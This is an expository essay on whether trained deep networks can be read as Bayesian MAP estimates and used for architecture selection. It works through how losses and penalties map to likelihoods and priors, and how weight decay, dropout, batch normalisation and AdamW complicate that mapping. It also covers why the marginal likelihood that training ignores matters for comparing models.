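# Deep Networks as Bayesian MAP Estimates, and What That Gives for Model Selection

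## What it means to read a trained network as a Bayesian estimate

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training searches for the weights that minimize the error on example data plus a penalty on large weights. Under suitable assumptions, the weights found by this search are also the most probable weights given the data, which Bayesian statisticians call a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In *A Statistical Theory of Deep Learning via Proximal Splitting*, Polson, Willard and Heidari (2015) argued that Bayesian methods for comparing models can therefore be used to choose a network's design: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the nonlinear functions it applies. This is attractive because the usual way of choosing a design takes a lot of computation, but the argument has a gap, which takes some background to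 explain.

### Layers, weights and activation functions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets (the biases, which count as weights too), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh write this as

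$$h^{(l)} = g^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $h^{(l-1)}$ is the vector coming out of the layer below, $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are the weights and biases, and $g^{(l)}$ is the activation function. Popular choices for $g$ include the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\max(0, a)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The nonlinearity is essential. Without it, two layers compute $W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, which is just one matrix times $x$ plus one vector, so a single layer could do the same job.

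Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer, or the length of the vector $h^{(l)}$. Some papers include the output layer when counting depth, and others count only the hidden layers between input and output. Depth, width and activation functions together make up the architecture. *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1995) illustrates the theory with a very small network that has one input, one hidden layer of four units with the tanh activation function (an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1), and one linear output. It has 13 weights, eight feeding the hidden layer and five feeding the output. *Deep Learning* (Polson and Sokolov, 2017) mentions a speech-recognition network with 11 layers and over 100 million weights.

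Theory offers only loose guidance on which architecture to use. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network with a single hidden layer and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily well. But the width required may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and adding layers is often a more efficient way to gain the same flexibility. The theorem doesn't determine how many layers a given data set needs.

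### Training, overfitting and the validation set

For a problem with numerical outputs, the usual training objective is

$$E(w) = \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(y(x_n; w) - t_n\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Here $w$ collects all the weights, $y(x_n; w)$ is the network's output for the $n$th input, $t_n$ is the corresponding output in the data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The sum is the loss, which measures misfit. The last term is the penalty, known as weight decay or the L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. When the outputs are categories, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct category, summed over the examples. Either way, training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of $E$ with respect to every weight and moves all the weights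 a small step downhill. On large data sets, each step uses only a random batch of examples.

A network can have a low training loss and still predict poorly on new data, because it may have overfitted, matching accidents of the training sample that do not recur elsewhere. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on the same problem and plotted each network's training error against its error on unseen test data. The networks that fitted the training data best were not the ones that predicted best. Training error is therefore not a sound basis for choosing an architecture, because it will nearly always favour the most flexible candidate. Arbel and colleagues cite a result that a two-layer network with more weights than training examples can reproduce any set of outputs on those examples.

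Larger networks can predict better than smaller ones. Arbel and colleagues also describe "double descent", in which test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it can fit the training data exactly, then falls again beyond that size. Counting weights is therefore also a poor way to choose an architecture.

The standard remedy is to hold some data back. A practitioner splits the data into three parts, trains every candidate network on the training set, keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation set, and uses the test set once at the end for an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's error. This procedure measures error on new data fairly directly, but it uses up data and computing time. Every example in the validation set is missing from training, which hurts in fields such as medicine where examples are scarce. The number of candidates also grows quickly. Four depths,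 five widths, three activation functions and six penalty strengths require 360 training runs. If each layer of a five-layer network has its own penalty strength, again with six options, a single architecture has 7,776 combinations.

Bishop and MacKay both describe Bayesian methods for comparing networks and setting many penalty strengths at once from the training data alone, so all the data can go toward both fitting and comparison.

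### Bayes' rule for weights

Write $D$ for the training data and $M$ for the model. Bayes' rule for the weights is then

$$p(w \mid D, M) = \frac{p(D \mid w, M)\; p(w \mid M)}{p(D \mid M)} .$$

In words, the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by a normalising constant.

The prior, $p(w \mid M)$, is the probability distribution over weights before seeing the data. It is usually broad and centred on zero, because all we expect of any particular weight is that it won't be very large. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w, M)$, is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed outputs. If the network outputs a single number, the likelihood also requires an assumption about noise. Bishop makes the common one, that the observed outputs have a Gaussian distribution around the network's output. The posterior, $p(w \mid D, M)$, is the distribution over weights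 after seeing the data. It is typically much narrower than the prior, because most settings of the weights fit the data badly. The normalising constant, $p(D \mid M)$, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. This is the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence.

MacKay defines $M$ to include the architecture, the noise assumption and the penalty, so two networks with identical layers but different penalty strengths are different models.

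An invented case with one weight shows the rule at work. Suppose the weight can only be 0, 1 or 2.

| Weight | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.26 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.031, the normalising constant, and dividing each product by it gives the posterior. The MAP estimate, the weight with the highest posterior probability, is 1 here. It can be found without the division, because dividing every product by the same constant does not change which one is largest.

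The same holds for a real network, where the weights vary continuously and the sum becomes an integral over all of them at once:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid w, M)\, p(w \mid M)\, dw .$$

For Bishop's small network this integral has 13 dimensions, but training doesn't need to compute it. With squared error and an L2 penalty, minimising $E(w)$ is equivalent to maximising the likelihood times the prior. The integral does not depend on $w$, so it does not change which $w$ gives the maximum. MacKay (1992) notes in *Bayesian Interpolation* that people commonly ignore this constant for that reason, but that it becomes important when comparing models rather than fitting one.

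### From the 1990s to the 2015 claim

The Bayesian reading of network training predates deep learning. Buntine and Weigend (1991), in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, interpreted the penalty term as a prior probability and offered approximate Bayesian methods for pruning weights, putting error bars on predictions and comparing network structures. MacKay developed the comparison of networks furthest. He credited the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images, and traced its logic to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys's work of the 1930s. He then applied it to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992). Wolpert (1993), in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, already called the MAP reading the "conventional" Bayesian justification for training a network, but disputed whether the most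 probable weights were the right thing to look for.

Two decades later, Polson, Willard and Heidari wrote a paper mostly about an optimisation method that splits the training problem into simpler pieces and handles penalties with sharp corners, such as those that push many weights to exactly zero. They treat the trained network as a MAP estimator throughout. In a short section on architecture design, they write that, thanks to this view, "we can seamlessly apply Bayesian model selection tools to determine optimal architecture design", including the choice of link functions, the number of units and the number of layers.

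The rest of that section offers less than the sentence suggests. Polson and colleagues give one sentence to the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods and the central tool of Bayesian model comparison. They devote the rest to an information criterion, a score that combines the fit at the estimated weights with a penalty for complexity. In 2017, Polson and Vadim Sokolov again described deep networks as regularised MAP estimators. They called the marginal likelihood a natural way to tune the settings of the prior, but now named computational tractability as the obstacle. To choose the number of units in a layer, they turned to dropout, a technique that randomly removes units during training.

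The 2015 claim uses "link functions" differently from statisticians. *Generalized Linear Models* (Nelder and Wedderburn, 1972) describes a family of models with three parts: an outcome whose distribution belongs to a certain class, a weighted sum of the inputs, and a "linking function" that connects the distribution's parameter to the weighted sum. In logistic regression, a familiar example, the outcome is yes or no and its mean is the probability $\mu$ of a yes. The link is the log-odds, $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$, which the model sets equal to the weighted sum $\eta$. Solving for $\mu$ gives $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, the logistic sigmoid. So the sigmoid at the output of a network is the inverse of a link function, as Meila notes in *Lecture III* of a course on statistical learning.

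Polson and colleagues call the nonlinear function at any layer a link function, and their table of "Link (activation) functions" includes the sigmoid, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the larger of two values). They use the term because they see a deep network as a generalised linear model whose link is defined recursively through the layers. The analogy is reasonable at the output, but a hidden layer has no observed outcome, and so no mean for a function to link to anything. A statistician asked to select a link function would think of alternatives to the log-odds at the output, whereas the 2015 claim covers the choice between, say, tanh and ReLU throughout the network.

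### The constant that training leaves out

To compare two architectures, a Bayesian applies Bayes' rule a second time, now to the models themselves:

$$p(M \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M)\, p(M) .$$

If both models were equally plausible beforehand, their ranking depends only on $p(D \mid M)$, the constant that can be ignored when finding the MAP estimate.

A second invented model also has one weight that can be 0, 1 or 2, but with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and likelihoods 0.0025, 0.1 and 0.0025. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.001, 0.020 and 0.001. At its best weight, this model fits the data better than the first one did, with a likelihood of 0.1 against 0.06, and its highest product is also larger, 0.020 against 0.018. Someone comparing only the two MAP solutions would therefore pick the second model. But its products add up to 0.022, against 0.031 for the first model,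 so Bayes' rule favours the first by about 1.4 to 1. The second model fits well at only one setting of its weight, and the MAP estimate does not show how badly it fits at the others.

With three possible weights, the missing sum is easy to compute. With thousands or millions of continuous weights, it becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly, and a training run gives only one setting of the weights. Can that setting, together with whatever else is easy to compute around it, give an estimate of $p(D \mid M)$ good enough to choose between depths, widths or activation functions?

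## How a training loss becomes a log-posterior, and when the match is exact

The Bayesian programme starts from the claim that the weights produced by training are the MAP estimate. The claim follows from a few lines of algebra, but it rests on assumptions about the optimiser, the penalty and the data, and ordinary deep-learning practice breaks most of them.

### The identity, line by line

Take Bayes' rule for the weights, take the logarithm of both sides and flip the signs:

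$$-\log p(w \mid D, M) = -\log p(D \mid w, M) - \log p(w \mid M) + \log p(D \mid M).$$

The last term does not contain $w$. If the model treats the examples as independent of one another given their inputs, the likelihood is a product over examples and its logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log p(w \mid D, M) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(t_n \mid x_n, w) \;-\; \log p(w \mid M) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

A training objective has its minimum at the MAP estimate when the loss on each example equals the negative log-probability of the observed output and the penalty equals the negative log-prior. Each equality only needs to hold up to an additive constant that doesn't depend on $w$.

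Exponentiating takes us back to the posterior itself:

$$p(w \mid D, M) \propto \exp\left(\log p(D \mid w, M) + \log p(w \mid M)\right).$$

Both Polson papers make a sign error at this step. Polson and colleagues give the exponent as $-\log p(y \mid \hat y) - \phi(W)$, where $\phi$ is the penalty, but it should be $+\log p(y \mid \hat y) - \phi(W)$. Polson and Sokolov incorrectly put a minus sign in front of both logarithms. As printed, the formulas give higher posterior density to weights that fit the data worse. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the objectives both papers then minimise have the right signs.

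### Losses as likelihoods, penalties as priors

Four pairs cover most of practice. Here $d$ is the number of weights.

| Term in the objective | Probability assumption | Constant left out |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $\frac{\beta}{2}(y-t)^2$ | Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$ | $\frac12\log(2\pi/\beta)$ |
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p_k$ | Categorical: the output is category $k$ with probability $p_k$ | none |
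| L2 penalty, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Independent Gaussian priors, mean 0, variance $1/\alpha$ | $\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi/\alpha)$ |
| L1 penalty, $\gamma\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | Independent Laplace priors, density $\frac{\gamma}{2}e^{-\gamma\lvert w_i\rvert}$ | $d\log(2/\gamma)$ |

The first row comes from taking minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density $\sqrt{\beta/2\pi}\,\exp(-\frac{\beta}{2}(y-t)^2)$ of the observed output, centered on the network's output. The other rows work the same way. Cross-entropy is the simplest case because it is already a negative log-probability, with no additive constant and no noise level to specify.

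The constants can be ignored only while $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks with an extra output that predicts the noise variance for each input. The full Gaussian loss reduces to ordinary squared error if the variance is 1 everywhere. When the network predicts the variance, the loss must keep its logarithmic term. Without that term, training could make the loss arbitrarily small by increasing the predicted variance for every input.

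The Laplace prior in the last row is different from the Laplace approximation, despite the shared name. The prior's density has a sharp peak at zero, so the MAP estimate under it often sets many weights to exactly zero, which is why people use L1 penalties to prune networks. The prior and the posterior both assign zero probability to a weight being exactly zero, so the exact zeros are a property only of the posterior's mode.

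A Gaussian prior on the weights also does not imply a Gaussian prior on what the units compute. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that the implied prior on a unit has heavier tails with each layer, so extreme values are more plausible in deeper units. The same L2 penalty therefore implies different priors on the units in networks of different depth.

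### From a weight-decay setting to a prior

Software usually minimises the mean loss and not the sum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying the whole expression by $N$ does not move its minimum. The first term becomes the summed negative log-likelihood and the second becomes $\frac{N\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the prior precision is

$$\alpha = N\lambda .$$

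With $N = 50{,}000$ examples and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the precision is 25 and the prior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. Someone who trains with these settings is in effect assuming that about 95% of the weights lie between −0.4 and 0.4. $N$ is the size of the whole training set, even though each step uses only a batch, because the batch mean estimates the mean over all the examples.

Under this formula, the same $\lambda$ on a data set twice as large implies a precision of 50. But a prior shouldn't tighten because more data arrived. To hold the prior fixed, $\lambda$ has to scale as $1/N$, so reusing the same $\lambda$ on data sets of different sizes changes the prior each time.

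For regression with $\ell_n$ equal to half the squared error, the conversion becomes $\alpha = N\lambda\beta$, where $\beta$ is the noise precision. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, $\beta$ is 4, and the settings above imply a prior precision of 100 instead of 25. The MAP weights depend only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, but the marginal likelihood depends on both values. Comparing models by marginal likelihood therefore requires a value for $\beta$, which the regression run leaves undetermined.

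A prior precision of 25 seems to be the right order of magnitude. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) lists prior precisions that maximise an approximate marginal likelihood, including 18.9 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 value corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.0014, nearly three times 0.0005. The fitted value also depends on the network, so the comparison doesn't support a more precise conclusion.

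Many users of these methods don't do the conversion. *Laplace Redux* (2021), a guide to the Laplace approximation with accompanying software, describes choosing the prior variance after training, without regard to the weight decay used in training. This is convenient, but the trained weights then maximize the posterior under the prior implied by the weight decay, not under the prior chosen afterward.

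### Whether training reaches the peak

The MAP estimate is the global minimum of the objective, but a network's objective has many local minima, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the lowest. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, a software paper that relies on the MAP interpretation, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in passing that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning.

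Early stopping halts training once validation error stops improving, deliberately giving up on reaching the minimum of the training loss. Weight decay also leads away from that minimum, as a one-weight example shows. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) analyses the loss $\frac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$, which has curvature $a$ and its minimum at $c$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, gradient descent converges to $ac/(a+\lambda)$, which lies between 0 and $c$. Apte counts this as a failure because the loss there is higher than at $c$. A Bayesian would call it the right answer because it is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

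Now drop the decay, start at $w = 0$ and stop after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. The weight has got as far as $c\,(1-(1-\eta a)^T)$, which also lies between 0 and $c$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the penalty that early stopping imitates:

$$\lambda_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{a\,(1-\eta a)^T}{1-(1-\eta a)^T}.$$

For ten steps of size 0.1, the precision of the equivalent Gaussian prior is 0.95 when the curvature is 0.1, 0.54 when it is 1, and 0.005 when it is 5. Curvature varies widely across directions in a real network, so early stopping acts roughly like a Gaussian prior that is strong along flat directions and very weak along steep ones. But the curvature comes from the training data, so nobody could have specified this prior before seeing the data. The prior is also centred on the random starting weights rather than on zero.

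Noise is another reason that training may not end at the peak. Suppose every step of gradient descent with weight decay $\gamma$ also receives random Gaussian noise of variance $D$. The weights then never settle. According to *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning, the share of time they spend near any setting $w$ is eventually proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{D}\lVert w\rVert^2 - \frac{2}{D}L(w)\right).$$

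With $D = 2$ and $L$ the summed negative log-likelihood, this is exactly the posterior under a Gaussian prior of precision $\gamma$. A run of this kind ends at a random draw from the posterior, not at its mode. The noise from ordinary random batches varies in size with the weights and the direction, so an ordinary run is not exactly a search for the mode or a draw from the posterior.

### Training with no penalty

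Leaving out the penalty amounts to giving every setting of the weights the same prior density, so the MAP estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, as Arbel and colleagues note. A constant density over an unlimited range cannot integrate to one, so this prior is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper. The best weights may still exist, but the marginal likelihood has no definite value, because multiplying the constant density by ten multiplies the marginal likelihood by ten without changing the best weights.

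For classifiers, there may not even be a best set of weights. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, doubling its output-layer weights makes it more confident in each answer and lowers the cross-entropy, and every further doubling lowers it again.

### Augmented data

Image classifiers usually train on altered copies of each image, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured versions. These copies are not new observations, so the likelihood should count each image only once. If each of the 50,000 images has ten copies, treating them all as independent examples raises the implied prior precision from 25 to 250 and makes the posterior much narrower than the evidence justifies. The MAP weights are the same under either count, because multiplying the whole objective by ten doesn't move its minimum. The mistake affects only quantities that depend on the height and width of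 the posterior, such as the marginal likelihood.

Averaging the loss over the copies fixes the count, but the averaged loss may not be the negative logarithm of any probability distribution over the categories. Suppose a network with two categories gives the first a probability of 0.9 on one copy of an image and 0.5 on the other. Averaging the log-losses is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$ for the first category and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.22$ for the second. These add up to 0.89 instead of 1. Averaging the probabilities themselves, to get 0.7 and 0.3, would give a proper likelihood, but standard training code doesn't do this.

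### Dropout as a prior

Dropout corrupts the data differently, by setting randomly chosen inputs or units to zero at each training step. For a linear model with squared error, its average effect has an exact Bayesian form, which Polson and Sokolov state. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping an input. (Their text calls it the probability of removing one, but the formula works only the other way round.) A randomly masked input has mean $p\,x$ and variance $p(1-p)\,x^2$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the prediction, which for a weight vector $w$ comes to

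$$\lVert t - pXw\rVert^2 + p(1-p)\sum_j s_j w_j^2, \qquad s_j = \sum_n x_{nj}^2 ,$$

where $X$ is the table of inputs with one row per example. Writing $v = pw$ for the weights that the model uses once training is over turns this into

$$\lVert t - Xv\rVert^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j s_j v_j^2 .$$

This is ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty), except that each weight has its own penalty strength, set by the typical size of its input. When the inputs are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every least-squares coefficient by $p$, the probability of keeping an input, so $p = 0.5$ halves the coefficients.

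Polson and Sokolov call the implied prior a "g-prior", after a standard choice in Bayesian regression. The match is loose because a true g-prior uses the whole matrix $X^\top X$, including the correlations between inputs, while dropout involves only its diagonal. A prior can legitimately depend on the inputs in regression, where the model takes them as given. But $s_j$ is a sum over examples, so this prior grows stronger with every new example, unlike a fixed prior, which the data gradually outweigh.

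The result doesn't carry over exactly to networks with hidden layers, because it requires the average prediction over all masks to equal the prediction of one network with scaled-down weights. Take a ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, d_1 + d_2 - 1)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are each 1 or 0 with equal probability. It outputs 1 only when both inputs survive, so its average output is 0.25. With the average inputs $d_1 = d_2 = 0.5$, it outputs 0. In a deep network the variance term also depends on products of weights from different layers and on which units are active, so it isn't a penalty on the weights that could stand for a prior. With cross-entropy, the expected loss doesn't split into a fit term and a variance term.

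In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani instead interpreted dropout training as variational inference, which picks a family of manageable distributions and finds the member closest to the true posterior. Each draw from a distribution in their family is a copy of the network with randomly chosen units removed. Training with dropout and an L2 penalty approximately minimises the distance to the posterior, so the trained weights are the parameters of an approximate posterior, not its peak. To predict, one leaves dropout on, runs the network many times and averages the outputs.

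The idea was influential because it seemed to provide uncertainty estimates with no extra effort, but later work has challenged it. Arbel and colleagues cite a finding that the resulting predictive distribution gives zero probability to the predictive distribution implied by the original model. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) reports experiments in which the spread of a dropout network's predictions shrank towards zero as the network got wider, even with weight decay of 0.0005. On Gal and Ghahramani's account, the spread should depend on the weight decay and not directly on the width.

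### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation takes the value coming into a unit, subtracts its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. Multiplying all the weights $w$ feeding that unit by a positive number $c$ also multiplies the value, its mean and its standard deviation by $c$. The output of the step doesn't change, so the loss is the same for $w$ and $cw$, but the L2 penalty on these weights is multiplied by $c^2$. Shrinking nonzero weights therefore always lowers the objective, and at zero the normalisation step divides zero by zero, so the objective has no minimiser and there is no MAP estimate.

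The posterior survives, oddly enough. Split the weights into a length $r$ and a direction $u$. The likelihood depends only on $u$, so the data carry no information about $r$, and the posterior for $r$ is the same as its prior. A Gaussian prior treats all directions alike, whatever its precision. It follows that $\alpha$, for these layers, affects neither the exact Bayesian predictions nor the exact marginal likelihood. The penalty strength looks like a modelling assumption and expresses no belief at all about the function the network computes. (It does upset Laplace's method, which relies on a peak.)

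Practical software adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, which restores a minimum at some tiny weight length, but real training stops long before reaching it. In the meantime, the penalty shrinks the normalised layers. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that, in a network with two such layers and an ordinary output layer, trained at several decay strengths, the normalised layers shrank far more than the output layer. This shrinkage changes the training dynamics, because a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. Weight decay on a normalised layer therefore mostly controls the effective learning rate, which *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) defines as the nominal rate divided by the length of the weights.

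Batch normalisation also stops the loss from being a sum of separate terms, one per example. During training, the output for one image depends on which other images share its batch, so the image and the weights alone don't determine the probability of its label. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) reconciles batch normalisation with weight decay through a variational interpretation, but its assumptions include uncorrelated units within each layer, normalisation in every layer, and large data sets and batches.

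### AdamW and the prior it implies

The conversion $\alpha = N\lambda$ also assumes that the weight decay is part of the objective. For plain stochastic gradient descent, *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) confirms that adding an L2 penalty to the loss is exactly equivalent to shrinking the weights slightly at each step. But most large models train with Adam or one of its relatives, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is divided too, and the update still targets a minimum of the penalised loss. AdamW, the variant in common use, shrinks the weights directly, without this division, so its update no longer corresponds to an L2 penalty and therefore no longer corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

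Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges, it converges to a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the unpenalised loss with every weight kept between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), the candidate is the true solution. The proof covers training on the full data set at every step, with a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite. The bound arises because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's own typical size. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the result is roughly +1 or −1, however large or small the gradient is, and the decay can balance it only when the weight reaches $1/\lambda$ in size. A weight that settles at a smaller size must therefore have a gradient of zero.

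This limit has a different Bayesian reading. Minimising a negative log-likelihood inside a box is MAP estimation under a uniform prior on that box. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the box runs from −10 to 10 for every weight, which is a very weak prior for a network whose weights are mostly far smaller than 1. The box doesn't depend on the size of the data set, so multiplying $\lambda$ by $N$ gives a meaningless number. A similar result holds for Muon, an optimiser that has replaced AdamW in some large training runs since 2025. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon's version of weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch any vector, which corresponds to a uniform prior over matrices that satisfy the limit.

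### Weight decay in large language models

Recent work on large models treats weight decay as an optimisation setting, and its results are hard to explain if weight decay acts as a prior. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with AdamW and a range of decay strengths. With 20 tokens of training text per parameter, strengths between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss, well above the usual default of 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 beat 0.3 and 1.0. A fixed Gaussian prior would also call for less decay as data grow, but AdamW's decay isn't a Gaussian prior, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The best strength also depended on whether the models would be fine-tuned later, which a prior on the weights has no reason to do. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models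 on reasoning tasks, the strength that had given the best final performance was higher than the one that minimised validation loss in four of the five groups of models and equal in the other.

Results from single-pass training, where a model sees each piece of text only once, support the same conclusion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares models of 1 billion parameters with and without weight decay. Over one pass through 96 billion tokens, decay didn't help, and removing it made training converge faster. When the training text was 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, decay gave better final results. The single-pass result may not conflict with the gains that Han and colleagues found from strong decay, because 96 tokens per parameter is closer to their longer runs, where less decay was better. The difference between one pass and 96 fits the old explanation that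 weight decay protects against overfitting, which can happen when text is repeated but mostly doesn't in a single pass.

A penalty removed before the end of training has no effect on the MAP estimate for the final objective, but it can still affect the weights that training produces. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter run with weight decay only early in training. When decay was switched off, weight norms were 12% to 16% of those in a run without decay, and at the end of training they were still only 60% to 66% as large. In smaller runs of the same kind, the smaller weights left by early decay kept taking larger relative steps until the end.

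Large language models now train on far more data points than they have weights, which makes overfitting unlikely, so weight decay is mainly useful for keeping training stable. Apte therefore scales the decay down with the learning rate, so that it fades away by the end of training. For plain gradient descent, with suitable learning rates and a strongly convex loss, Apte proves that the weights then converge to the minimum of the unpenalised loss. In tests on language models with 72 to 930 million parameters, the largest model matched the best validation loss of standard training in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. In Bayesian terms, the aim of such a run is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the remaining decay is there to help optimisation.

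## What a single best set of weights leaves out

Even if training ends exactly at the peak of a proper posterior, it returns one setting of the weights, while the posterior spreads its probability over many. Leaving out the other settings matters only if they would have made different predictions.

### Mode, mean, sample, average and ensemble

The first invented one-weight model had posterior probabilities of 0.16, 0.58 and 0.26 for the weights 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that for some new input the model gives a "yes" a probability of 0.9 if the weight is 0, 0.3 if it is 1, and 0.8 if it is 2. The MAP estimate is 1, so the MAP prediction is 0.3. A posterior sample is a weight drawn at random from the posterior, so its prediction could be any of the three. Posterior averaging uses all of them, each weighted by its probability:

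$$0.16 \times 0.9 + 0.58 \times 0.3 + 0.26 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53 .$$

Anyone who predicts with the most probable weight answers "no", and anyone who averages answers "yes", by a small margin.

The posterior mean averages the weights instead of the predictions. Here it is 1.10, which is not one of the allowed values. In a real network, if a hidden unit uses tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's function unchanged. Under a prior centred on zero, both versions have the same posterior density, so each of these weights has a posterior mean of zero, as Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. A network with those weights gives every input the same output. In papers that predict with a "posterior mean", the term therefore nearly always refers to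 the centre of an approximation fitted around one peak.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture but were trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network is roughly a MAP estimate, or at least a local peak of the posterior. The networks are usually counted equally, whereas posterior averaging would count a broad peak more than a narrow one of the same height.

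### Is MAP estimation Bayesian?

MAP estimation uses a prior, a posterior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, calls it "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single hypothesis. For Wilson, a method is Bayesian mainly because it averages over the weights. A flat prior, for example, has no effect on which weights training finds, but it can have a large effect on the average. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly describe MAP estimation as close in spirit to maximum likelihood and don't count it as the full Bayesian approach.

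The best reply, from the same essay, is that ordinary training can count as approximate Bayesian inference, with a single spike at the trained weights standing in for the whole posterior. If the posterior is sharply peaked, the spike approximates it reasonably well and averaging changes almost nothing. So the disagreement is more about whether the data determine the network than about the word "Bayesian". Wilson thinks the data usually don't, citing work that found wide valleys of low loss containing networks that make meaningfully different predictions on test data.

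On this view, a deep ensemble approximates posterior averaging better than a single network does because it places spikes at several good settings of the weights instead of one. In an earlier version of the essay (2019), Wilson argues that an accurate average doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior, only evaluating the posterior at the settings that contribute most to the average. This is a fair defence of using ensembles for prediction, but not for estimating quantities such as the marginal likelihood, which depend on how much of the prior's probability each region holds.

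### The peak moves when the coordinates change

The MAP estimate also depends on how the modeller writes the model down. Take 10 trials with 2 successes, and a uniform prior on the success rate $p$. The posterior density is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^8$, which is highest at $p = 0.20$. Now describe the same model by its log-odds, $\theta = \log(p/(1-p))$. A density measures probability per unit of length, and the change of variable stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so the density has to be multiplied by $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. The result is proportional to

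$$p^3(1-p)^9 ,$$

which is highest at $p = 3/12 = 0.25$.

Both versions have the same prior, the same data and the same probability for every range of success rates, and only the location of the peak differs. Posterior averaging avoids this problem, giving the next trial a 0.25 probability of success in either set of coordinates. In this example, that value happens to equal the second peak. The marginal likelihood is also unaffected, because it too is an integral.

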